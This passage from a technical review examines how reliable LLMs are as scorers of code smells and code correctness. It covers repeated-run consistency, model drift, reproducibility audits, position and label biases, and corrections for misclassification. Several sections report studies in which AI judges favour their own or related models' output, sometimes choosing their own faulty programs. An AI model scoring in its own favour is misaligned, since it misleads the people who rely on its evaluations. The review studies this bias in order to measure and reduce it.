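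The GPT row may not be a separate measurement. Zhao and colleagues also report the accuracy of GPT and Qwen3-4B under 12 versions of the prompt. On hard code generation pairs, GPT's accuracy is exactly 20.35 percentage points above Qwen3-4B's in all 12. The other tasks and difficulty levels show the same kind of fixed difference, except where GPT's accuracy stops at 97.50%. Two models tested separately would not produce this pattern. GPT's consistency rates also follow Qwen3-4B's closely, so they are weak evidence about GPT unless the researchers can explain the match.

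### Consistency on smells

In *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection*, Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) repeated their runs on actual smells. GitHub Actions workflows are configuration files that tell the code-hosting service GitHub how to build and test a project. One of the 19 smells is a job without a time limit, which can keep running long after something has gone wrong. The researchers tested three models that return a score or label instead of written text, using 1,710 pairs of a workflow and a smell.

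Two of the three models gave the same verdicts in all three identical runs. The third, Jev 1.13, gave the same verdict all three times for 97.1% of the combinations. These rates are much higher than those Zhao and colleagues reported, but the models, tasks and settings all differ.

Gheyi and colleagues then edited the workflows in ways that should not affect the smells. Two models that had always given the same answers on repeated runs changed more than 3% of their verdicts. Their overall F1 barely changed, which can happen when new errors and new correct answers offset each other. A developer who only reformats a file could therefore see a warning appear or disappear, even with a scorer that always gives the same answer for the same text.

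### What repeated runs and voting can fix

Suppose a scorer flags a particular test in 70% of runs. Two independent runs give the same result if both flag the test (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or neither does (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so they match 58% of the time. A team could instead run the scorer five times and use the majority result. The probability that at least three of the five runs flag the test is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.84.

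| Runs per verdict | Test flagged | Two verdicts agree | Correct if the test is smelly | Correct if the test is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 84% | 73% | 84% | 16% |
| 25 | 98% | 97% | 98% | 2% |

Taking a majority vote over more runs makes the verdict more consistent, whether or not it is right. If the scorer usually flags a clean test by mistake, a vote over 25 runs will almost certainly flag it too. Voting corrects an error only if the scorer gets that item right in most runs.

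Taking the majority verdict of three runs made no useful difference for Jev 1.13. Its F1 was 79.64% with the vote and 79.69% with a single run. Few verdicts changed between runs, and most of the errors were the same each time, so voting could correct little.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, gives a more favourable example. LLMs scanned the same JavaScript code for security flaws five times, and the researchers compared their reports with those of Snyk's own static analysis tool. Of 158 distinct findings that matched the tool's, 134 (85%) appeared in all five scans. Of 161 that did not match, only 22 (14%) appeared in all five, and 80 appeared just once.

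Keeping only the findings that appeared in every scan would therefore raise the share that match Snyk's tool from 50% to 86%, but would also discard 24 matching findings. Some of the other discarded findings may be real flaws that the tool missed. Still, repeating scans can filter out unstable reports, which would be useful for smells if unstable flags also tend to be wrong.

A single consistency rate doesn't show how a scorer's instability is spread across items. A rate of 90% could mean that the scorer gives its usual verdict about 95% of the time on every item, or that its verdict never changes on 80% of the items and is random, with even odds, on the rest. In the second case, voting would not improve accuracy, and the team would do better to send the unstable items to a person. Two runs are not enough to find all of these items, because half of them would get the same verdict twice by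 chance. With five runs, only about 6% of them would get five identical verdicts.

### The same model name, months later

A commercial model's general name, such as "gpt-4o", can cover several versions. Researchers can pin one version by using its dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13". OpenAI promises not to change a pinned model in ways that affect its output. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) could not test this promise in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* because too few of the studies they repeated had pinned a version.

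Providers can also change the software and hardware that run a model. With each answer, OpenAI returns a code called a system fingerprint that describes this setup. Researchers can tell from a new fingerprint that the setup has changed, but they cannot use an old one to restore the earlier setup. Pinning also does not help when a provider retires a model. Retired models obstructed at least four of the 18 studies that Angermeir and colleagues examined most closely.

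The largest difference between old and new results came from a study by Pan and colleagues, in which GPT-4 translated programs between programming languages. The original success rate for translations from Python was 79.9%, but 15 new attempts averaged about 52%, with a 95% range from 46% to 55%. For Go, the rate fell from 85.5% to between 50% and 55%.

Pan and colleagues had not said which version of GPT-4 they used, so the new team had to choose one. The team also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Either step could explain some of the difference, so a change in the model may not be the cause.

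A change of model version can also reverse which of two prompts works better. Ahmed and colleagues found that adding certain information about the code to a prompt improved code summaries in Java, Python and PHP. When Angermeir and colleagues repeated the study with what may have been a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the addition still helped slightly in Java but made the summaries worse in Python and PHP. A prompt that researchers tuned to detect smells with one version could likewise lose its advantage with another.

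A team can measure drift in its scorer by running it on the same set of items at intervals, as Baltes and colleagues recommend. The team also needs two runs on the same day to see how much the verdicts vary by chance. Suppose the same-day runs agree on 190 of 200 items, but runs three months apart agree on only 170. Random variation explains about ten of the 30 changed verdicts, and the rest suggest that the model or its setup has changed.

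### When another team repeats a published study

Angermeir and colleagues started with 85 papers on LLMs from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those seemed to include everything needed to repeat the study, but only five could be run. The researchers ran each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and checked whether the original results fell within the 95% range of the new ones.

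| Task in the original study | Original results within the new range | Reproduced? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code | 0 of 2 | No |
| Summarising code | None | No |
| Writing text-search patterns | 5 of 26 | No |
| Detecting security flaws | About two thirds | Partly |
| Extracting structure from program logs | 25 of 32 | Partly |

None of the five studies was fully reproducible by this standard. The standard is strict, since about one result in 20 would fall outside a 95% range even if nothing had changed. In the log study, the results outside the range were still close to the originals, often within 0.02.

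Detecting security flaws is the task most like smell detection, because the model has to judge whether a piece of code has a problem. With one prompt, precision ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 runs. The original figure of 75.2% lies inside that range, which can make the study look reproducible, but the range is so wide that it would include almost any figure a moderately successful detector might produce. Accuracy with the same prompt stayed between 50% and 54%.

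Most of the 85 papers failed at an earlier stage. Code or data was missing for 35 and too incomplete to use for another 15. Eight identified their model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". These failures don't show that the original findings were wrong, and five successful attempts to run a study are too few to estimate how many published results would be reproduced.

In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 for seven kinds of obstacle to reproduction, which they call "reproducibility smells". They did not rerun any experiments.

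| Obstacle | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Restricted access or unclear licence | 35.9% |
| Missing or incomplete code | 35.5% |
| Unclear versions of models, data or software | 32.2% |
| Missing details of the computing environment | 21.1% |
| Missing model files, prompts or settings | 9.2% |
| Missing or poorly described data | 8.0% |
| Poor instructions | 3.6% |
| None of these | 13.3% |

The 13.3% partly reflects a broad definition. Relying on a commercial model can count as restricted access, even if the researchers documented everything they did. The figure for unclear versions is more worrying, because researchers can usually avoid that problem. That figure rose from none of the seven papers in 2020 to 41% of the 169 papers in 2025. The years are not fully comparable, though, because the sample for the last two came mainly from three top conferences.

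Conferences award badges to papers that share their material or have had it checked by reviewers, but these badges are a poor guide to whether a study can be repeated. Siddiq and colleagues found unclear versions in half of the 34 papers with badges from 2025. Angermeir and colleagues found that about half of the papers with a badge for reusable material no longer met the badge's conditions a year later.

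### What the audits imply for smell studies

Neither audit reports separate results for smell studies, so the audits' failure rates may not apply to them. A smell study is in some ways easier to repeat than a study of code generation, because the scorer returns a label and nobody has to compile or run the code. A new team still needs the exact code samples, the reference labels, the prompts and the script that parses the replies.

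Random variation matters more in small samples. With about 30 candidates per smell, as in the study by Souza and colleagues, a scorer that repeated 90% of its verdicts would change about three on a second run. That could reverse the order of Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder on Large Class. Three of the four models in that study have published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so a new team can run them again, but access to GPT-5 mini depends on OpenAI.

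If a study publishes every verdict, other researchers can still check and use its results after the model becomes unavailable. He and colleagues could compare GPT-4-turbo with a matched human baseline because earlier researchers had released the model's individual scores. Readers could also use published verdicts to settle questions such as whether a smell study has swapped its precision and recall columns.

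### What the guidelines recommend

Baltes and colleagues wrote their guidelines as a group of 22 researchers, including Angermeir. They separate requirements from recommendations, which a study may depart from for good reason. The advice most relevant to smell scorers addresses specific failures:

| Advice | Status | Failure it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Give the exact model version, the chosen settings and the date of the runs | Required | A later team has to guess which "GPT-4" the study used |
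| Report default settings too | Recommended | The provider changes a default, and the new runs use a different value |
| Publish all the prompts, with their templates | Required | A small difference in format changes the verdicts |
| Keep the full replies | Recommended | The provider retires the model, and nobody can check its verdicts |
| Repeat the runs and report the spread | Recommended | Readers take one lucky run for typical performance |
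| Report how the verdicts on each item vary | Recommended | An average hides the items on which the scorer keeps changing its mind |
| Check a sample against human experts | Recommended | The scorer repeats the same mistakes, and its consistency passes for accuracy |

The advice on prompts matters because prompt format alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points in research cited by Baltes and colleagues.

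Repeating runs can be inexpensive. Angermeir and colleagues ran the security study 30 times with eight prompts for about $36. The translation study cost about $30 per run, so they stopped at 15. Baltes and colleagues suggest choosing the number of runs by calculating the precision needed, or by adding runs until the average and spread stabilize. They also describe a stricter counterpart to pass@k that counts an item only if all k tries are right. With k = 5, a scorer that is right on 90% of independent tries would meet this standard 59% of the time.

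The guidelines set out a procedure for validating model judgements. Two or three experts judge a first group of items together and write down their decision rules. They then rate the next group separately, measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, discuss the differences and revise the rules. Once alpha has stayed above 0.8 for two or three groups, one person can rate the rest. The researchers then compare the model's verdicts with these human ratings.

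Baltes and colleagues follow Krippendorff's advice to discard ratings with an alpha below 0.667 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. Few existing datasets would meet this standard. Of the nine sets of human ratings that He and colleagues used for summaries, commit messages and readability, one reached 0.8 and six fell below 0.667. Developers who rated smells without shared rules have often agreed even less.

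The guidelines are a reasonable response to known failures, but there is no direct evidence yet that following them makes results easier to reproduce. Angermeir and colleagues looked for features that the more reproducible studies shared, such as a pinned version, and found none. With only five studies, they would probably have missed even a strong effect.

### Open-weight models as a remedy

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy that the provider cannot silently update or withdraw. Researchers can also publish a checksum, a short code computed from the model file, so that others can confirm they have the same file. Baltes and colleagues recommend including at least one open model as a baseline whenever researchers can choose the model.

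Open weights don't remove random variation. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had the lowest consistency rates in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The output can also change with the hardware and with quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. A study should therefore name the exact model file and the level of quantization. Researchers who run an open model through a cloud service have less control, because the service chooses the hardware and software.

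Open models often trail the best commercial ones, and the larger ones need expensive hardware. For smells, the loss of accuracy may be modest. In the study by Ghadimi and colleagues, the open model GPT-OSS 120B was the best of seven models at choosing the right label, although the commercial models it beat are no longer among the leaders. A team that wants the strongest scorer can use a commercial model for its main results and run an open one on the same items. Later researchers could then repeat the open model's part of the study as described and check the commercial model's verdicts against its saved replies.

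## Biases from presentation and from the choice of model

A scorer is biased if its verdict changes when nothing relevant to quality has changed, or if the verdict depends on which model does the scoring. Repeated runs do not remove a bias, because every run is skewed in the same direction. For example, GPT-4o rejected far more correct programs when Jin and Chen also asked it for an explanation and a fix. Prompts that assert the code is clean can also bias smell grades.

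### Labels attached to an answer

Zhao and colleagues tested how far a label can change a model's choice between two programs. They used the CodeJudgeBench pairs, each with one correct answer, and added a short note about each answer to the prompt. In one version, they described the first answer as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second as an unrefined draft.

The researchers always put the label under test on the first answer. They showed each pair in both orders, so each label was on the correct answer half of the time and gave no information about which answer was correct.

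The table shows the results for newly written programs, in percent. "Right first" is the accuracy when the correct answer came first, and "right second" is the accuracy when it came second. "Chose first", calculated from these two figures, is how often the model picked the first answer.

| Label on the first answer | Qwen3-4B: right first | Right second | Chose first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: right first | Right second | Chose first |
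|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 68 | 75 | 46 | 61 | 44 | 58 |
| Confident tone | 76 | 67 | 55 | 93 | 8 | 92 |
| Refined version | 77 | 65 | 56 | 87 | 17 | 85 |
| Follows a standard handbook | 72 | 72 | 50 | 78 | 24 | 77 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74 | 70 | 52 | 74 | 32 | 71 |
| From a well-known model | 70 | 76 | 47 | 66 | 39 | 64 |
| From the scorer's own model family | 67 | 74 | 47 | 64 | 46 | 59 |
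| Preferred by 90% of developers | 61 | 76 | 43 | 58 | 47 | 56 |
| Rich formatting and trivia | 64 | 80 | 42 | 55 | 50 | 52 |
| Long and detailed | 58 | 80 | 39 | 30 | 72 | 29 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose mostly by the label, picking the first program between 29% and 92% of the time depending on the label. Its accuracy, averaged over the two orders, stayed between 50% and 55% with any label or none, so it could hardly tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

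Qwen3-4B was more accurate, averaging 69% to 73%, though its accuracy figures exclude its many unreadable replies. The labels changed its choices much less and mattered mainly for pairs that were hard to judge. On hard code repairs, the "refined" label raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 43% to 62% when the correct answer came first, and lowered it from 55% to 37% when the correct answer came second. On easy repairs, the same label changed accuracy by about 3 points or less.

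A scorer that cannot judge the code has some reason to rely on a note that one version has been edited for correctness, but the person whose code is under review often writes such notes. Comments and commit messages that call code "cleaned up" or "simplified" could influence a smell scorer in the same way, although Zhao and colleagues did not test smells.

They also report large effects for GPT. On test generation, its accuracy fell from 77.46% to 62.51% when the note attributed the first answer to the well-known model AlphaCode2. The paper's introduction attributes this fall to the distracting note about formatting and trivia, but the accuracy with that note was 60.96%. The researchers tested GPT only with the correct answer first, so the fall shows that GPT chose the labelled answer less often, but it doesn't show whether GPT became worse at judging tests.

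These GPT figures are also doubtful because, as noted earlier, they differ from Qwen3-4B's by a constant amount. With this label, both models' accuracy fell by exactly 14.95 points. The evidence for label effects therefore comes mainly from two small Qwen models, and stronger scorers may be harder to influence.

According to Zhao and colleagues, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon and colleagues, 2025) showed that redundant code can also mislead LLM scorers, even when it does not change what a program does. This is clearly a bias if the scorer is judging correctness, but it may not be if the scorer is judging smells, because redundant code makes a method longer and harder to read. A fairer test for smells would change something that the smell's definition excludes, such as a comment praising the design.

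### Which answer comes first

Even without labels, the order of two answers can decide the outcome. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B tended to choose the first program and Qwen3-4B the second. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on answers to general questions, not code. The judges were one model from each of four open families, all now old: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judged every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements.

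In 55.4% of pairs, the model picked a different answer after the swap. Random variation alone cannot explain a rate this high. Suppose a model prefers one of the answers and picks it with probability p each time, whatever the order. The chance that two independent judgements disagree is then

2 × p × (1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 50% when p is 0.5. Gemma's rate was 78.8%, which fits a model that ignores the content and picks the first answer 88% of the time.

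Llama and Qwen had reversal rates of 47.3% and 42.1%, which Awuni and colleagues say are not enough on their own to distinguish random variation from a milder effect of order. However, across all four models, the first answer won 77.8% of the comparisons. A pair with a stable winner produces one choice of the first position and one of the second. If the models had picked the first answer both times in every unstable pair, the overall share would be 55.4% + 44.6% / 2 = 77.7%, almost exactly the observed share. Nearly all the reversals, including those by Llama and Qwen, therefore seem to come from a preference for the first position.

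### Why a high score for one's own work is not yet bias

Self-preference is a scorer's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards the output of related models. A high score alone does not show either bias. If one model solves 80 of 100 tasks and another solves 50, even a perfect scorer will prefer the first model's answers more often.

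Self-preference is easier to assess in code because tests can show which of two programs is correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used MBPP+, a set of programming tasks with tests, and ran similar experiments on mathematics and factual questions. Eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The prompts did not identify which model wrote each answer, and each model judged every pair in both orders.

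The researchers then looked only at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and calculated two measures:

- The deserved share is the percentage of the scorer's choices of its own answer that were right.
- The harmful rate is the percentage of cases in which the scorer chose its own answer although only the other one was correct.

The table gives the results for code from five of the larger models. Each figure is an average over the seven opponents, except where the table names GPT-4o.

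| Scorer | Chose its own answer, all pairs | Deserved share | Deserved share against GPT-4o | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 11% | 87% | 67% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 64% | 10% | 68% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 81% | 31% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31% | 85% | 40% | 63% |

Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models are mostly right when they prefer their own answers. That conclusion depends heavily on the opponents, most of which were weaker than these scorers (there were seven). The share of self-preferences that are correct works like precision, so it rises when the scorer's own answer is usually the correct one. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own program over one by the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it was right 98% of the time, compared with only 40% when the other program was by GPT-4o.

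The harmful rate does not depend directly on how often the scorer's own answer is correct, but it is calculated from small samples. Qwen2.5-72B's rates against individual opponents include 87.5% and 90.0%, which would match 7 of 8 tasks and 9 of 10 tasks.

A high harmful rate may also come from misunderstanding the task rather than from self-preference. A model that misunderstood a task when it wrote its program may misunderstand it again when it judges the two programs. Another model with the same misunderstanding would prefer the same faulty program, despite not having written it. To isolate self-preference, researchers need to know how other scorers of similar skill would judge the same pair.

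### Separating quality from preference in general text

General answers have no tests, so researchers need another way to account for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers on criteria such as completeness, and three people rated each answer. The researchers then fitted this formula, simplified here:

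model's score = leniency + slope × human score + bonus for own output + bonus for family output

The leniency term accounts for a model that scores all answers generously, and the slope shows how closely the model's scores follow the human ratings. For example, if the slope is 0.8, the bonus for a model's own output is 0.25 and there is no extra leniency, the model gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own when humans rate both at 0.5.

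The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output. The GPT and Claude models also favoured output from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral models did not. Llama 3 8B scored its own output more harshly than that of other models. These effects were small, but so were the differences in quality between models. A self-preference of about 0.02 was comparable to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

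The adjustment depends on the quality of the human ratings, which had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, partly because most answers got similar high scores. If the ratings are noisy, the formula corrects for only part of the real difference in quality, and the remainder can look like a bonus. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with scores from models of other families, so noise in the human ratings is less likely to explain the whole effect.

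In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced human ratings with the combined verdict of three other language models. Qwen2.5-72B showed no self-preference by this measure. It preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of comparisons, while the three other models preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%.

This method can make a lack of skill look like self-preference. When comparing its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B preferred its own 41.7 percentage points more often than the outside models did. But a scorer that picked at random would choose its own answers half the time, so if they deserved to win 8% of comparisons, the gap would be 42 points without any self-preference. The finding that larger models are less biased may therefore mostly reflect their greater skill at judging.

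### Crossed panels

Awuni and colleagues used a crossed panel, in which every scorer judges the output of every model, to measure whether models favor answers from their own family. Each model judged answers from another model in its family and from other families, but not its own.

A crossed panel allows two comparisons, but only one removes the effect of quality. The table gives the average support for an answer, where 50% means the answer won as often as it lost. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

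| Family | Its answers, judged by its own family | The same answers, judged by the other three families | Other families' answers, judged by this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 48.6% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 46.0% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 50.1% |

The Qwen scorer gave 62.0% support to Qwen answers and 46.0% to the rest, while the Yi scorer supported its own family's answers and the others almost equally. Qwen also wrote the best answers on average and Yi the worst, so these figures may overstate Qwen's bias toward its own family and understate Yi's.

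Comparing scorers on the same answers gives a different result. The Qwen scorer gave Qwen answers 7.6 points more support than the other three scorers did, and the difference for Yi was also 7.6 points. The difference was positive for all four model families and averaged 6.7 points.

The family preference did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgements on a subset of the answers. Familiarity may partly explain it. On average, the scorers gave each piece of text in answers from models in their own family about twice the probability they gave to text from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%, though the researchers warn that the reduction does not prove a cause. Familiar text may also have qualities that merit a higher score.

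Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, including some released in late 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all the answers to 100 questions, and the researchers then kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. They measured how often a model chose its own answer regardless of which answer was shown first. They then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in similar pairs written by other models.

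Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. Stronger models were often no less biased.

The baseline does not show how other scorers would have judged LongCat's answers. If most models rate its style higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do, part of the 31-point difference would come from that general preference. Only three of the 100 questions asked for code, so the study cannot show how these models score their own programs.

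### Whether models go easier on smells in their own code

Models differ in how readily they flag smells. In the study by Souza and colleagues, Llama-3.3 flagged 23 of the 30 Large Class candidates and GPT-5 mini flagged 12. A team that switches from Llama-3.3 to GPT-5 mini could get about half as many warnings for the same code.

None of the five studies of self-preference and family preference used smell labels. Their results make it plausible that a model would overlook smells in its own code, but the results of Yang and colleagues also make the opposite plausible. A test would need code from several models, with each model scoring all of it. Suppose that models A and B each write 100 methods, and flag these shares as smelly:

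| Scorer | Methods by A | Methods by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 30% |
| Model B | 35% | 45% |

Model A is more lenient than model B, which can look like self-preference. A flags far fewer of its own methods than B does, but it also flags 15 percentage points fewer of B's methods. If A instead flagged 45% of B's methods, as B does, and still only 20% of its own, the two models' rates would differ only on A's code. That could be because A favours its own code or because B flags too many of A's methods. Deciding between these explanations would require human labels or further scorers.

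### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy for order bias in comparisons is to have the model judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If a changed verdict counts as a tie, a model that always picks the first answer gives neither answer an advantage. However, many pairs then end without a winner, as 55.4% did in the study by Awuni and colleagues. Swapping also doesn't remove the effect of a label that moves with the answer, because the label biases the model towards the same answer in both orders.

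Hiding the author's name is easy and sensible, but it solves only part of the problem. When Zhao and colleagues told two Qwen models that the first program came from their own model family, the models chose it less than 1 percentage point more often. Attributing the program to a well-known model raised its selection rate by 5 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 1 point for Qwen3-4B. In the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues, the scorers often chose their own faulty programs even when the prompt named no author.

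Rewriting all the answers in one style also hides stylistic clues. When Chen, Wang and colleagues did this with general text, the gap between a model's preference for its own answers and the outside verdict fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. For code, an automatic formatter can remove differences in spacing and layout, but a deeper rewrite could add or remove the smells under study.

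A panel of scorers from different model families dilutes each scorer's preference for related models. If one of four equally weighted scorers favours a related model by 6.7 points, the panel's average support for that model rises by about 1.7 points. The preferences largely cancel if they are similar in size and every model in the comparison has one related scorer on the panel. They do not cancel when models are compared with human programmers, because the humans have no related scorer.

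The choice of models for a panel can greatly affect its outcomes. Awuni and colleagues report that 18.5% of outcomes changed when they replaced the balanced panel with one in which a single scorer came from the same model family as one of the candidates. Some of this change probably comes from differences in skill and in sensitivity to order. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family.

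In the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues, harmful self-preference fell when models reasoned before giving a verdict instead of answering with a single letter. On mathematics, the rate fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B. Models trained to reason at length had rates between 15% and 35%. The researchers report that the relative reduction was larger for code than for factual questions. Longer reasoning may explain only part of the improvement in the models trained for it, because they were different models judging their own, different answers.

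Reasoning models can also be biased scorers. On general text, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B overrated its own answers by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version. The difference is about 11 of 500 questions, so it is weak evidence that reasoning made the bias worse.

Yang and colleagues had models choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the models with a substantial bias. The researchers describe starting from a method that scored each answer separately, so some of the reduction may come from the change to direct comparison. A similar approach for smells would ask about each symptom in turn, but its effect on self-preference would need to be tested separately.

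## What scoring errors do to smell rates and comparisons

Teams often add up a scorer's verdicts to estimate what share of a code base has a smell, or whether one model writes cleaner code than another. The scorer's errors carry over into these totals, and they cancel out only if the number of smelly methods it misses equals the number of clean ones it wrongly flags.

### The apparent smell rate

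Suppose 180 of 1,000 methods have Feature Envy, and a scorer has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. It flags 144 of the 180 smelly methods and 82 of the 820 clean ones. The apparent smell rate is therefore 22.6%, while the true rate is 18%, and only 64% of the flags are correct. With prevalence p, recall r and specificity s, the formula is

apparent rate = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

The same scorer gives these results at other prevalences:

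| True rate | Apparent rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 18% | 22.6% | 64% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 80% |
| 60% | 52.0% | 92% |

False positives and false negatives cancel out when exactly a third of the methods are smelly. The raw rate is too high when fewer are smelly and too low when more are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the break-even point for any imperfect scorer in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

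Rearranging the formula shows how the apparent rate responds to real changes:

apparent rate = (1 − s) + p × (r + s − 1)

For this scorer, the apparent rate is 10% plus 0.7 times the true rate. A code base with no smells would still appear to have a rate of 10%. If a team halved its true rate from 18% to 9%, the apparent rate would fall from 22.6% to 16.3%, a reduction of only 28%.

### How two equally smelly sources come to look different

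If a scorer has the same recall and specificity on code from two models, the apparent gap between their smell rates is smaller than the true gap, but the models are still ranked correctly. If the scorer's recall or specificity differs between the models, it can produce a gap even when their true rates are equal. Suppose models A and B both write smelly methods 18% of the time, and the scorer's recall is 0.80 on both, but its specificity is 0.90 on A's code and 0.95 on B's. The apparent rates are then 22.6% for A and 18.5% for B, a false gap of 4.1 percentage points.

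Scoring more code doesn't remove a false gap between models. With 10,000 methods from each model, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 1.1 points, so an ordinary significance test would show a significant difference where none exists.

A scorer's specificity can differ between two models' code because one model's clean methods come closer to the cut-off, or because the scorer prefers code from its own model family. The specificity of rule-based tools can also vary with the source of the code. The older test smell detector that Panichella and colleagues checked for Assertion Roulette was accurate on JTExpert's tests, but their figures imply that it flagged at least 71% of the EvoSuite suites that didn't have the smell. A comparison of the two generators using this detector would have reflected its errors as well as any real difference between the tests.

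Ouédraogo and colleagues compared the smells in their LLM-written tests with those in 14,469 EvoSuite tests and 779,585 tests written by people. Samples this large leave almost no random error, but the comparison still depends on tsDetect and JNose making similar errors on all three kinds of test.

### Correcting the rate

If recall and specificity are known, solving the formula for p gives the true rate:

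corrected rate = (apparent rate + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

For model A, this is (0.226 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.70 = 18%. For model B, it is 0.135 / 0.75, also 18%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM scorers.

The correction can fail if the error rates come from another sample. If the team had measured a specificity of 0.95 on another project and used it for model A, the corrected rate would be 23.5%, further from the truth than the raw 22.6%. Lee and colleagues assume that recall and specificity stay the same even when prevalence changes. This is doubtful for smells. A project with many severe smells is likely to have more obvious cases than one with a few minor smells, and a scorer's recall will probably be higher on those.

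The correction also becomes unstable when r + s is close to 1, meaning that the scorer flags smelly and clean items at almost the same rate. In the study by Souza and colleagues, r + s − 1 was 0.09 for Llama-3.3 on Feature Envy. Dividing by 0.09 turns an error of one percentage point in the apparent rate into an error of about 11 points.

The main danger in comparisons is applying the same error rates to sources on which the scorer has different ones. If the team averaged the two specificities above and used 0.925 for both models, the corrected rates would be 20.8% and 15.2%, and the false gap would grow from 4.1 to 5.7 percentage points.

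*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case of this in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology exam questions, and two LLM scorers marked the answers right or wrong. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row uses a method described in the next section.

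| Method | Scored by Mistral Large | Scored by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake two to three times as large. Both scorers were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. For Gemma 3, r + s − 1 was only 0.09 with one scorer and 0.18 with the other, so even correcting with separate error rates gave intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead.

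Fiedler recommends reporting r + s − 1, known as Youden's J, for each source and the difference between sources. A large difference is a clear warning that the error rates differ, but a small one is not enough to justify assuming they are the same. If the scorer had a recall of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95 on model B, J would be 0.70 for both models, yet the apparent rates would still differ by 5 points. Studies should therefore also report recall and specificity separately.

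### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a small set of human labels with a large set of model verdicts without needing recall or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientific data in general. To estimate a smell rate, it works as follows:

1. The scorer judges a large set of methods, which gives a raw rate.
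2. People label a small random sample from the same code base.
3. The scorer judges that sample too. Its smell rate minus the people's rate is an estimate of its bias.
4. The team subtracts this bias from the raw rate.

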